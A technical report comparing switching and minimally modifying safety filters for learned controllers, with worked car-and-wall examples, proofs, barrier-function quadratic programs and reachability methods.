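# Switching to a Backup Controller or Minimally Correcting Each Action: Two Designs for Runtime Safety

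## Two ways to keep an untrusted controller safe

A controller is the part of a machine that computes, many times a second, what its motors, brakes or control surfaces should do next. Engineers can prove in advance how a simple controller will behave, but they usually cannot do this for a neural network. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) credit learned controllers with extending control to complex machines that are otherwise hard to handle. But they list no built-in guarantee for controllers trained by model-free reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error without a model of the machine.

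Runtime assurance is a way to use such controllers without proving them safe in advance. The designer places a small trusted component, called the safety filter, between the controller and the machine. The filter receives each proposed action and the machine's current state, then outputs the action that the machine carries out. It usually passes the proposed action through unchanged, but if that action would lead to an accident, the filter overrides or alters it.

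Commercial aviation gives an idea of the standard that a controller may have to meet. As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain, the industry counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at one in a billion flight hours, and a builder has to show that the aircraft stays safe under any failure likelier than that. A single aircraft flying around the clock would need about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, so testing alone will not settle the matter. With a filter in place, most of the burden of proof moves to the filter, which is much simpler than the controller it checks. Its verification does not get harder as the controller grows more complex, and nobody has to repeat it after retraining the controller. (Hobbs and colleagues add that a filter is no substitute for having some confidence in the controller itself.)

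In principle, this division of labour does not reduce performance. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2024), in *The Safety Filter*, show that there is a perfect filter, which blocks only actions that would make a later accident unavoidable. A designer who optimises the controller behind that filter for its task alone gets the same best result as one who optimises for task and safety together. Nobody can compute the perfect filter for most real robots, so practical designs approximate it.

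### The brake and the throttle

Suppose a learned program is driving a car straight at a wall with the accelerator pressed to the floor. One kind of safety filter does nothing until the last moment when full braking can still stop the car short of the wall, then discards the program's command and brakes fully. Another kind starts earlier. It eases off the throttle, then brakes lightly, then harder, at each moment changing the program's command only as much as safety requires.

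The filter that slams on the brakes is a switching filter, and Simplex is the best-known architecture of this type. The filter that eases off is a minimally modifying filter. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, also describes these two options, changing the command as little as possible or transferring control to a verified backup. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by their possible outputs. A switching filter outputs either the controller's action or the backup's, while a minimally modifying filter can output any permitted action and picks the one closest to the controller's.

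A filter that changes each action as little as possible can still brake abruptly, because if it waits until the last safe moment to intervene, full braking is the only safe action left. Barrier filters, the most common minimally modifying type, avoid this by limiting how fast the car may approach the edge of the safe region. Predictive filters, the other main type, accept an action only if they can plan a safe trajectory from the state it leads to.

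### States that break no rule and are still doomed

The state of a machine is a list of numbers that is enough to predict how it will move, given the actions its controller takes. For the car, the state is its position and velocity. The action is what the controller sets at each step, within the limits of the hardware. For the car, the action is its acceleration, which is negative when braking.

The primary controller is the high-performance, unverified controller whose actions the filter checks. It can be a neural network or a person. In the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, it is the pilot. The backup controller is a simpler, trusted control law that can keep the machine safe from any state in the safe set. The F-16's backup just rolls the wings level and pulls up. Papers also call the primary controller the "nominal", "advanced" or "complex" controller, and the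 backup the "recovery", "reversionary" or "safety" controller.

The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. For the car, these are the states in which it has not hit the wall. If two aircraft flying in formation must stay at least 30 metres apart, the set contains every state in which they are at least that far apart.

Some of these states are unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has hit nothing, so it is in the constraint set. But to stop in two feet it would have to brake at about 167 times the acceleration of gravity, which no car can do, so it will certainly hit the wall in about a hundredth of a second. A filter that checked only whether the car was touching the wall would not detect a problem until the collision.

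So a filter needs a smaller set, called the safe set. This is the part of the constraint set in which suitable actions can keep the machine for all future time. No computer can check infinitely many future moments one by one, but control invariance makes this unnecessary. A set of states is control invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted action keeps the state inside the set. The same then holds at each later state, so if the set also lies inside the constraint set, the machine can always avoid breaking a rule.

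Finding a set with this property is often easy. A robot standing still in an empty spot can stay there forever, so the stationary, collision-free states form such a set. But as Hsu and colleagues point out, customers may not want a robot that never moves. Designers want a large safe set because the primary controller is free to do its job only inside it. The largest possible safe set is called the viability kernel.

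Kim and colleagues make the same distinction, but they use "safe set" for what this report calls the constraint set.

### The wall in numbers

The car and wall problem is simple enough that we can work out the largest safe set by hand. In Hobbs and colleagues' setup, x1 is the vehicle's position, which is negative before it reaches the wall at 0. The velocity is x2, positive towards the wall. The action u is the acceleration, which ranges from -1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). The position changes at the rate x2 and the velocity at the rate u. The constraint set is every state with x1 ≤ 0.

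Take a vehicle moving towards the wall at velocity x2, and apply full braking. The velocity falls by one unit per unit of time, so the vehicle stops after x2 units of time. Its average velocity over that stretch is x2/2, so it travels a distance of x2²/2 before it stops. The room available is the distance to the wall, -x1. The vehicle can stop in time exactly when

x2²/2 ≤ -x1.

Doubling both sides and collecting the terms gives the safe set for motion towards the wall:

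h(x) = -2·x1 - x2² ≥ 0.

A vehicle that is standing still or moving away from the wall is safe at any position up to the wall, so the condition is just -x1 ≥ 0.

The number h(x) is twice the gap that would remain if the vehicle braked fully from now on. At two units from the wall, the highest safe velocity is 2, since h is then 4 - 4 = 0. At half a unit, a quarter of that distance, the highest safe velocity is halved to 1.

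A vehicle at x1 = -1 with x2 = 2 cannot stop before the wall, because it needs two units of distance and has only one. Here h is 2 - 4 = -2, and even with the brakes fully on, the vehicle hits the wall at a velocity of about 1.4.

The set is control invariant. While the vehicle moves towards the wall, h changes at the rate -2·x2·(1 + u). Under full braking, u = -1 and the rate is zero, so the margin stays constant until the vehicle stops, after which it can stay put or back away. Any gentler action makes h shrink. Some action therefore always keeps the vehicle inside the set, and on the edge, where h = 0 and the vehicle is still moving, full braking is the only one. Outside the set, no permitted action can stop the vehicle before it hits the wall, because full braking already gives the shortest stopping distance, so the set is the viability kernel.

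The guarantee holds for the real machine only as far as the model is accurate. If the brakes deliver only 80 per cent of what the model assumes, a vehicle on the edge of the set, at x1 = -2 with x2 = 2, needs 2.5 units to stop and hits the wall. One remedy is to require that the set stay invariant under every disturbance within a stated bound, which generally makes the set smaller.

### Explicit and implicit safe sets

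The inequality h(x) ≥ 0 describes the safe set explicitly, using a formula that is worked out in advance and that the filter evaluates at each step. Deriving the formula took a few lines of algebra for the wall, but it may be infeasible for a robot with many joints. The standard numerical method for general nonlinear systems computes the largest safe set on a grid of states. Hsu and colleagues put its practical limit at about six state variables, because the work grows exponentially with the number of variables.

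The alternative is to test states one at a time while the machine runs, without a formula. The filter simulates the backup controller forward from each state over a fixed time called the horizon. The state passes if the simulated machine breaks no rule on the way and ends in a small set that the designer already knows to be safe. The states that would pass form a safe set, which is called implicit because nobody writes it down.

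In the wall example, the backup controller brakes fully, and the small known set contains the states in which the vehicle is short of the wall and either standing still or moving away. From x1 = -1 and x2 = 1, the simulated vehicle stops half a unit short of the wall, so the state passes. The state x1 = -1 and x2 = 2 fails because the vehicle hits the wall. With a long enough horizon, the test gives the same results as the formula.

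A short horizon can make the filter reject safe states. If the filter simulates only one unit of time, a vehicle fifty units from the wall with a velocity of 1.5 fails the test because it is still moving at the end of the simulation, even though it is in no danger. Kim and colleagues note that lengthening the horizon enlarges the implicit set. With a horizon of zero, the implicit set is only the small known set. The implicit set also depends on the backup controller. If the backup brakes at half strength, the stopping distance doubles, and the highest velocity that passes at two units from the wall drops from 2 to about 1.4.

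An explicit set takes work in advance and has to be recomputed when the surroundings change, but checking it usually takes little computation. An implicit set adapts more easily because only the simulation needs new inputs, but it takes computing time at every step, and the prediction grows less reliable as the horizon gets longer. The simulation also checks only separate points in time, so it can miss a violation between two of them unless the designer adds a margin.

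"Implicit" and "explicit" describe how a filter defines its safe set, not how it intervenes. Schoellig and colleagues write that a predictive filter, which is a minimally modifying design, has a safe set "defined implicitly", by whether a feasible backup trajectory exists. Either kind of set can also be used with a hard switch, and engineers have built all four combinations. The F-16's system switches using an implicit set, while some lane-keeping systems switch using an explicit one. On Segway-type balancing vehicles, researchers have used minimally modifying filters with both kinds of set.

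### Where the designs came from

Simplex began as a way to let factories and defence systems upgrade their software while running, even if the new module contained errors (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*). In their demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum while members of the audience rewrote its control software and added bugs of their choosing. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the scheme in Sha's later paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001), as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance subsystem. Minimally modifying filters came out of control theory. Barrier functions were first used to verify systems on paper. Hsu and colleagues credit Wieland and colleagues with the first version for control and Ames and colleagues with refining it, and a 2014 paper on adaptive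 cruise control turned the idea into a runtime filter. Predictive filters draw on model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short trajectory at every step and carries out only its first action.

For the vehicle and the wall, both designs can use the same inequality, so any difference between them must come from how they act on it. An engineer choosing between them will want to know which is safer when the model is wrong or the computer is slow, which gives a smoother ride, which needs less computation, and which is easier to certify.

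## Mathematical analysis of switching to a backup controller

Hobbs and colleagues give two standard algorithms for deciding when a switching filter should hand control to the backup controller. Both treat time as a series of steps, because a computer updates its output at a fixed rate and the machine holds each action until the next update. A model F predicts the next state, F(x, u), from the current state x and the action u.

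### Checking the next state against a known safe set

The region-based filter needs a formula for a safe set S, such as h(x) ≥ 0 for the wall, and a backup controller that never takes the machine out of S. At each update it goes through four steps:

1. Read the current state x and the primary controller's proposed action u.
2. Compute the candidate state F(x, u), where the machine would be at the next update if it carried out u.
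3. If the candidate state is in S, output u.
4. Otherwise, output the backup controller's action for the current state.

The filter tests the candidate state and not the current one because a machine that has already left S may be beyond saving.

The safety proof is by induction. Suppose the machine is in S at some update. If the filter accepts the proposed action, the next state is the candidate state, which the filter has found to be in S. If the filter rejects the action, the backup controller acts from a state in S, so the next state is also in S. A machine that starts in S therefore stays there, and because S lies inside the constraint set, the machine never breaks a rule.

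Nothing in this argument depends on the primary controller, which could be a random number generator. But the argument does rely on these assumptions:

- The machine starts in S.
- No state in S breaks a rule.
- From every state in S, the backup's action is within the limits of the hardware and leads to another state in S.
- The filter knows the current state, and the model predicts the next one correctly.
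- The filter finishes its calculation before each deadline, and the machine carries out the result.
- No violation occurs between two updates.

The wall example meets the last condition because h only falls while the vehicle moves towards the wall under full throttle. If h is non-negative at the end of a step, it was therefore non-negative throughout the step. Other machines may need a margin if their h can dip below zero and recover within a step.

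The model need not be exact if the designer can bound the disturbances. The filter then accepts an action only when every state it might lead to is in S, and the backup has to keep the machine in S under every disturbance within the bound. The same induction then applies. Hsu and colleagues prove a general version with two conditions. First, the filter's check must approve an action only if the backup could keep the machine safe from every state that might follow. Second, whenever the backup's own action would pass the check, the filter must output an action that passes. That action need not be the backup's, so the theorem also covers minimally modifying filters.

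### Simulating the backup controller

The simulation-based filter defines the safe set S implicitly instead of by a formula. It computes the candidate state as before, then simulates the backup controller from that state for N steps. If no simulated state breaks a rule and the last one is in the small known region, the filter accepts the proposed action. Otherwise, it outputs the backup's action. Once the machine is in the small region, the backup must keep it there.

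The same proof requires the states that pass this test to form a set that the backup never leaves. Let x0 be a state that passes, and let x1, x2, ..., xN be the simulated states after it. If the backup takes over, the machine moves to x1. A new simulation from x1 visits x2 to xN again and then one further state. The repeated states break no rule, since they were already checked in the first simulation. The further state is in the small region because xN is in it and the backup does not leave it. So x1 passes too, and the induction for the region-based filter applies unchanged.

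The designer now has to prove invariance only for the small region, which is usually much easier, but the model has to be accurate for N + 1 steps instead of one. With bounded disturbances, the filter has to simulate the set of all states the machine might reach, and that set must end up entirely inside the small region.

In the wall example, with ten updates a second, full braking reduces the velocity by 0.1 per step. If the velocity is a multiple of 0.1, the simulated vehicle stops exactly at an update, and the simulation-based filter makes the same decisions as the region-based one. If the velocity is 0.05, the vehicle stops halfway between two updates, and the simulation misses the last 0.00125 units of forward travel. This is the largest possible error in this example, and a buffer of 0.00125 units removes it.

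### The wall at ten updates a second

Let the primary controller output u = 1, full throttle, at every update. Over a step of 0.1 seconds the position changes by 0.1·x2 + 0.005·u and the velocity by 0.1·u. Putting these into h = -2·x1 - x2² gives

change in h = -(1 + u)(0.2·x2 + 0.01·u).

Full braking (u = -1) leaves h unchanged, and full throttle changes it by -0.4(x2 + 0.05). The filter therefore accepts a full-throttle step exactly when h is at least 0.4(x2 + 0.05).

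In Hobbs and colleagues' own simulation, the vehicle starts at rest, 1.75 units from the wall, where h is 3.5. After n throttle steps h has fallen to 3.5 - 0.02·n², so the filter should allow 13 steps and reject the 14th. After 13 steps the vehicle is moving at 1.3 and is 0.905 units from the wall.

A start closer to the wall shows better what happens next. At x = (-0.6, 1.0), h is 1.2 - 1 = 0.2.

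| Update | x1 | x2 | h | h after a throttle step | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.600 | 1.0 | 0.20 | -0.22 | brake |
| 1 | -0.505 | 0.9 | 0.20 | -0.18 | brake |
| 2 | -0.420 | 0.8 | 0.20 | -0.14 | brake |
| 3 | -0.345 | 0.7 | 0.20 | -0.10 | brake |
| 4 | -0.280 | 0.6 | 0.20 | -0.06 | brake |
| 5 | -0.225 | 0.5 | 0.20 | -0.02 | brake |
| 6 | -0.180 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.02 | throttle |
| 7 | -0.135 | 0.5 | 0.02 | -0.20 | brake |

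Braking leaves h at 0.2 but lowers the velocity, and a throttle step uses less of the margin at low velocity. After six braking steps, a throttle step would use only 0.18, so the filter accepts one. This leaves almost no margin, and the filter then brakes for five steps, until the vehicle stands still at x1 = -0.01.

From there the vehicle goes round a loop of four states:

- At (-0.01, 0) the filter accepts throttle, which leads to (-0.005, 0.1), where h is exactly 0.
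- At (-0.005, 0.1) it brakes, and the vehicle comes to rest at (0, 0), just touching the wall.
- At (0, 0) throttle would push the vehicle through the wall. The filter outputs -1 again, which in this model accelerates the vehicle backwards, to (-0.005, -0.1).
- At (-0.005, -0.1) it accepts throttle, which brings the vehicle to rest at (-0.01, 0).

The output is therefore +1, +1, -1, -1, repeating every 0.4 seconds as long as the primary controller keeps proposing +1. This rapid alternation between the proposed action and the filter's correction is called chattering. The +1 step from (-0.01, 0) passes the filter's check with zero margin, so a rounding error could make the filter reject it. The vehicle would then repeat the same cycle 0.01 units farther back.

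The filter keeps the vehicle from ever breaking the rule, as proved, but the proof does not cover how often the filter's output may change.

### Buffers, latches and release conditions

A vehicle that touches the wall on every cycle has no margin for error, so designers usually have the filter enforce a smaller set than the one they have proved safe. The strip between the two sets is the buffer. For example, requiring h ≥ 0.1 instead of h ≥ 0 affects an approaching vehicle as if the wall were 0.05 units closer. The F-16's collision avoidance system offers pilots two buffer sizes, the smaller one for low-level flying.

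A buffer of fixed size protects less well at higher velocities. Suppose the brakes deliver only 80 per cent of what the model assumes, as in the earlier example, and the vehicle is on the edge of the set h ≥ 0.1. At 0.25 units from the wall, the filter allows a velocity of up to about 0.63, and the weakened brakes stop the vehicle exactly at the wall. At 2 units, the filter allows up to about 1.97, and the vehicle would need 2.44 units to stop. To cover weak brakes at every distance, the buffer would have to grow with velocity.

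Hobbs and colleagues also recommend a backup controller that moves the machine back out of the buffer after a disturbance has pushed it in. For a vehicle approaching the wall, full braking does this poorly because it leaves h unchanged. The vehicle regains no margin until it has stopped and begun to back away.

Some filters skip the one-step prediction and switch to the backup when the current value of h falls to a threshold ε. This threshold must be at least as large as the biggest drop in h that the primary controller can cause in one step. At a velocity of 2, a throttle step lowers h by 0.82, so ε must be at least 0.82 if the vehicle can go that fast.

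The inequalities in equations 23 and 24 of Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial, which give switching rules of this kind, appear to be reversed. As printed, equation 23 engages the backup when h(x) ≥ ε, which would use the backup deep inside the safe set and the primary controller at the edge. The surrounding text says the backup activates near the boundary, so the condition should be h(x) ≤ ε. Equation 24, for the simulated version, gives the condition for keeping the primary controller. The backup should instead engage when the safety margin drops below ε1 anywhere along the simulated trajectory, or when the final state is inside the small region by less than ε2.

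A filter also needs a rule for giving control back. In the runs above, the filter checks the proposed action at every update and returns control as soon as one passes. A latched filter keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition holds, such as a fixed time passing, the machine reaching a certain configuration, or a human operator reviewing the problem and handing control back. The F-16's system latches until the aircraft is on a course that clears the ground.

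Suppose the latch releases once the vehicle is no longer moving towards the wall. From (-0.6, 1.0), the filter now brakes for ten consecutive steps, and the vehicle stops 0.1 units short of the wall. The primary controller then applies throttle for three steps before the latch engages again, and three braking steps bring the vehicle to rest at -0.01. After that, it enters the same four-step loop as before. If only an operator could release the latch, the vehicle would stay 0.1 units from the wall, provided the backup held it still once it had stopped. The backup in the example always outputs u = -1, so it would keep driving the vehicle backwards.

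Latching does not weaken the safety proof, because the backup can run from any state in S for as long as necessary. However, it leaves the primary controller less time for its task.

### Backup controllers that nobody has verified

The region-based filter depends on a proof, made in advance, that the backup controller keeps the machine in S. The simulation-based filter can do without this proof if it stores the latest simulated trajectory that passed its check. If the backup later fails to produce a new trajectory that passes, the machine follows the stored one to its end. The backup can then be a neural network or any other black box, since it only generates trajectories for the filter to check.

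*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) analyses switching to a backup controller in full. The primary controller proposes an action, and the backup proposes a sequence of actions that begins with it. The decision module, which is the trusted part, checks that the sequence is permanently safe, meaning that the machine breaks no rule while it carries out the sequence and then repeats the last action forever. The module replaces its stored sequence with the new one only if the new one passes. The machine then carries out the first action in the stored sequence, and the module deletes that action from the sequence.

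Their proof again uses induction, this time to show that the stored sequence is permanently safe from the current state. After the machine carries out the first action, the rest of the sequence is permanently safe from the next state, and only another permanently safe sequence can replace it. The proof assumes that the machine starts with a safe stored sequence and that the module never accepts an unsafe one, but it assumes nothing about either controller.

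In the wall run, the sequence the filter accepts at update 6 could be one throttle step, five braking steps and then u = 0. If the backup controller crashes immediately afterwards, the machine carries out the five braking steps, stops at x1 = -0.01 and stays there.

A crash or a missed deadline is therefore no more dangerous than a bad proposal. If the check itself takes too long, the module abandons it and uses the stored sequence. The primary controller regains control as soon as a later proposal passes. The design's weak point is its dependence on the model, because the stored actions do not respond to disturbances as they occur. The check therefore has to show in advance that the actions are safe under every disturbance the designer allows for, which gets harder as the sequence gets longer.

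A module that rejected everything would also satisfy the safety proof, so Mehmood and colleagues add a second theorem. It shows that the primary controller keeps full control if each of its actions leaves some permanently safe sequence available, the backup always finds such a sequence when one exists, and the module accepts every permanently safe sequence. No real backup or module meets the last two conditions. But in a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, with neural networks that sometimes output unsafe commands, the design kept every pair of aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

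Checking only what the backup could do after one more step can make a filter too cautious. For example, a car about to cross a junction ahead of a lorry would stop in the lorry's path if it entered the junction and then braked. A simulation-based filter therefore makes it wait, even though driving straight across would be safe. Kim and colleagues identify this as a general weakness of filters that judge safety by the backup manoeuvre. The gatekeeper algorithm reduces this weakness by trying many switching times. It simulates the primary controller for some period, then the backup, and looks for the longest period that gives a safe trajectory. At the junction, it would find the trajectory that crosses first and brakes on the far side. Kim and colleagues prove that model predictive shielding, their name for the simulation-based filter, is the special case that tries only one switching time.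 Gatekeeper therefore lets the primary controller act in every state where shielding does, and possibly in more.

Gatekeeper has to predict the primary controller's future actions, which the simpler filters do not, so it cannot be used with a human pilot unless someone can model the pilot. It also stores the last trajectory the system committed to and keeps following it when no new candidate passes (*Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, 2025).

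### The least-restrictive filter

A switching filter intervenes least often when it uses the viability kernel, which is the largest safe set, and a backup that can keep the machine inside it. The standard way to compute this least-restrictive filter is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the grid method mentioned earlier.

The method starts from a function g(x) that measures how far a state is from breaking a rule, with negative values for states that break one. For the wall, g(x) = -x1, the distance left. It then works backwards from a horizon of H steps. Hsu and colleagues write the recursion as

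V_H(x) = g(x), and V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V_(k+1)(F(x, u, d)) }.

Here d is the disturbance, which the method assumes is always the worst possible. V is the smallest margin the machine will have between now and the horizon if its controller acts optimally. Once further steps no longer change V, the states with V(x) ≥ 0 are the largest safe set, and the action that achieves the maximum is the best backup action.

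For the wall with no disturbance, the value at (-0.6, 1.0) starts at 0.6, then falls to 0.505 when looking one step ahead and 0.42 when looking two steps ahead. It reaches 0.1 after ten steps and stays there because the vehicle has stopped by then. This final value is half of h, as it is whenever the vehicle approaches the wall at a velocity that is a multiple of 0.1. The vehicle always does so in the worked run, so the region-based filter there was already the least restrictive one. Hsu and colleagues show that the simulation-based filter also becomes least restrictive if its known region is the largest safe set and its backup is the best possible.

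*DualGuard MPPI* (Borquez, Raus and colleagues, 2025) states the rule for continuous time without any prediction: use the primary controller while V(x) > 0 and the best backup action when V(x) = 0. A computer that checks this rule only at its updates can miss the moment when V reaches zero. At (-0.6, 1.0), V is positive, so the rule allows a throttle step. A tenth of a second later, h is -0.22, and even with full braking the vehicle hits the wall at a velocity of about 0.47. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) reports a milder case in simulation, where switching slightly late made the results differ from the theory. Testing the candidate state, as Hsu and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

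Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, extend the filter to machines that switch between modes with different dynamics. A hopping robot, for example, can push against the ground while it stands but has no control in the air. The controller chooses some mode changes, and others happen automatically. The extended value function V covers every combination of mode and state. If the primary controller's chosen mode change would lead to a state with V < 0, the filter substitutes the change with the highest V. It then applies the usual rule to the continuous action in the resulting mode. The proof first shows that the mode change cannot take the machine out of the safe set, because from a safe state at least one option, which may be to stay in the current mode, leads to a safe state. The existing continuous-time proof then covers the continuous action.

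In one simulation, a one-kilogram robot slides along the ground towards obstacles taller than its half-metre leg, under a primary controller that has no information about them. The filter does nothing until a collision is imminent, then makes the robot jump. In another simulation, a spacecraft can fire its thrusters for 60 seconds, then must wait 300 seconds before firing again. Its primary controller does nothing, but the filter still steers it clear of every obstacle. In both simulations, a decision took less than 0.2 milliseconds on average on a laptop processor, because the filter only looks up values that the designers computed beforehand. Most of the computation happens in that earlier step, where the work grows with the square of the number of modes.

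When a designer cannot obtain the largest set, they can enlarge a smaller one by adding backup controllers, since an action is acceptable if any of them could recover from it. The F-16's ground avoidance system has a single recovery manoeuvre, but a related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that uses recoverable regions certified in advance for different operating conditions and assembles the relevant ones while the robot drives. The filter can also switch from one backup to another during a recovery. Such switching needs its own rule, because alternating between two controllers that are each stable can make the system unstable. One standard remedy is a minimum dwell time, which keeps each controller active long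 enough for the disturbance from the last switch to die down. The filter's decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between updates.

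## Mathematical analysis of filters that change the action as little as possible

A minimally modifying filter finds the safe action closest to the proposed one, so it must describe the set of safe actions in a form that a computer can search quickly. Barrier filters do this by limiting how fast the safety margin h may shrink.

### From the edge of the safe set to the barrier condition

A machine that moves continuously can leave the safe set only through its edge, where h = 0. Under mild conditions, the machine stays in the set if and only if dh/dt ≥ 0 whenever h = 0 (Nagumo's theorem, 1942).

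This rule is hard to use in a filter, because the edge has no thickness. A machine that is inside the set at one check can be outside at the next without ever being checked on the edge. Hobbs and colleagues therefore give a condition that applies everywhere in the set and is looser away from the edge:

dh/dt ≥ -α(h).

Here α is any continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive number. At the edge of the set, the condition is again dh/dt ≥ 0. Inside the set, h may decrease, but the maximum allowed rate of decrease shrinks as h approaches zero.

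For α(h) = γh, the safety proof uses the rate of change of h·e^(γt). This rate is e^(γt)·(dh/dt + γh), which the condition keeps at zero or above, so h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(-γt). With γ = 1, the margin h can lose at most 63 per cent of its value in one unit of time, and it never reaches zero.

### The quadratic program

In many machines the action enters the equations of motion linearly: dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u. The rate of change of h is then linear in u too, and the barrier condition takes the form

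a(x)·u + b(x) ≥ 0,

where a is the gradient of h multiplied by g, and b is the gradient of h multiplied by f, plus α(h). The actions that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary. If up is the primary controller's proposal, the barrier filter solves

minimise |u - up|² subject to a·u + b ≥ 0 and the limits of the hardware.

A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. With one constraint and no hardware limits, no software is needed. If a·up + b ≥ 0, the filter outputs up unchanged. Otherwise it moves up straight to the boundary:

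u = up - a·(a·up + b)/|a|².

For the wall, a = -2·x2 and b = γh - 2·x2. At x = (-1, 1), h = 1. With γ = 1 and a proposed action up = +1, a·up + b = -3, so the formula gives u = 1 - (-2)(-3)/4 = -0.5.

When the action is a single number, the filter can handle hardware limits by clipping the result to the permitted range. With several actuators, clipping one may break the barrier condition even though another could have compensated, so the filter has to solve the full optimization problem.

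### When no permitted action satisfies the condition

The program has a solution only if some permitted action satisfies the barrier condition, and the designer has to show this for every state in the safe set. This is easy to show for the wall. Full braking gives dh/dt = 0, which is at least -γh whenever h ≥ 0, so any positive γ works. Hobbs and colleagues give a similar example of a spinning spacecraft with a cap on its rotational energy, where a solution always exists because zero thrust leaves the energy unchanged.

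A poor choice of h can make the condition useless. For example, if h is the distance to the wall, h = -x1, its rate of change is -x2. This does not contain u, so no action can affect whether the condition holds at that moment. Higher-order barrier functions handle such cases by also constraining further derivatives of h.

Several constraints can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues state the feasibility requirement for each constraint separately, which is enough when there is only one. When there are several, the designer must also prove that some action satisfies all of them at once.

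Outside the safe set h is negative, so the condition requires h to increase. If the actuators are strong enough, this returns a disturbed machine to the safe set. In the wall example, the safe set is already the largest possible, so the brakes are not strong enough. At (-1, 1.5) the condition requires u ≤ -1.08, which the hardware cannot deliver. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for when the program has no solution.

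### The wall again

For a vehicle moving towards the wall, dh/dt = -2·x2·(1 + u). With α(h) = γh the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ γh/(2·x2) - 1.

At (-1, 1) with γ = 1, the barrier filter permits nothing above -0.5, while the switching filter passes full throttle. With γ = 4, the limit is exactly +1, so the barrier filter also passes full throttle. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so the limit is -1 for every γ and both designs command full braking. γ therefore sets how early the barrier filter starts to act. From a standing start 1.75 units from the wall, with the throttle fully open, the barrier filter first intervenes at a velocity of about 0.66 if γ = 1 and about 1.10 if γ = 4. The switching filter did not intervene until 1.3.

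The table follows both filters from (-1, 1), with γ = 1, ten updates a second and a primary controller that always proposes +1.

| Time | Barrier: x1 | x2 | Output | Switching: x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | -1.00 | 1.00 | -0.50 | -1.00 | 1.00 | +1 |
| 0.5 | -0.57 | 0.73 | -0.59 | -0.47 | 0.90 | -1 |
| 1.0 | -0.28 | 0.43 | -0.58 | -0.14 | 0.40 | -1 |
| 1.5 | -0.13 | 0.17 | -0.35 | -0.02 | 0.10 | -1 |

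The barrier filter never brakes harder than 0.6, and it eases off as the vehicle slows.

Acting early can also protect against weak brakes, if the filter acts early enough. Suppose again that the brakes deliver only 80 per cent of the braking the model assumes. From (-1, 1), the switching filter allows two throttle steps and then brakes, and the vehicle hits the wall at a velocity of about 0.44. The barrier filter with γ = 1 still slows the vehicle to a very low speed before the wall. With γ = 4 it acts too late, and the vehicle hits it.

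A standard result about barrier filters favors a larger γ. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, shows that if model error changes dh/dt by at most e, the machine stays in a slightly larger set, which for α(h) = γh is h ≥ -e/γ. A larger γ makes this set smaller. But the result assumes that the filter can command whatever the condition requires once h is negative. A vehicle whose brakes are already fully on cannot brake harder, and in that case a smaller γ is safer.

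The continuous-time condition also has a gap when a computer holds each action for a tenth of a second. A vehicle at rest 0.005 units from the wall has x2 = 0, so the condition places no limit on u. Full throttle for one step brings the vehicle to the wall at a velocity of 0.1, with no way to stop. The discrete-time version closes the gap by testing the next state:

h(next state) ≥ (1 - c)·h(current state), with c between 0 and 1.

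By induction, h never becomes negative. If c = 1, the condition is h(next state) ≥ 0, which is the test the region-based switching filter uses. The two designs then accept the same actions and differ only in what they output after a rejection. After two throttle steps from (-1, 1), the vehicle is at (-0.78, 1.2), where h = 0.12, and both filters reject a third throttle step. The switching filter brakes fully and keeps the margin of 0.12. The minimally modifying filter commands about -0.5, the closest action that passes. This uses up the margin, so the filter has to brake fully from the next update on.

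### Barrier conditions along a simulated backup run

Everything described so far requires a formula for h. When nobody can derive one, a barrier filter can use an implicit safe set. The filter simulates the backup controller from the current state over a horizon T, as the simulation-based switching filter does, but then applies barrier conditions to the simulated trajectory.

Let φ(x) ≥ 0 describe the constraint set and let p(s) be the state that the simulation reaches after time s. As the real machine moves, every p(s) shifts with it. The filter requires that

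d/dt φ(p(s)) ≥ -α(φ(p(s))) for every s from 0 to T,

and applies a similar condition to the final state, which has to remain in the small known region. These conditions are linear in u, so the filter still solves a quadratic program. It can check only a finite number of times s, and a small extra margin covers the gaps between them.

To compute how fast p(s) changes, the filter needs the sensitivity of each simulated state to the current state. It computes this sensitivity during the simulation from an equation that contains the derivative of the backup law, so the law must be differentiable. A law that cuts off its output sharply at the hardware limits is not differentiable there, so Hobbs and colleagues replace the cut-off with a smooth function such as the hyperbolic tangent. A switching filter does not need a differentiable backup law.

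For the wall, with a backup that always brakes fully, the simulated distance to the wall after time s is -x1 - x2·s + s²/2. The condition at time s works out as

-x2 - s·u + γ(-x1 - x2·s + s²/2) ≥ 0.

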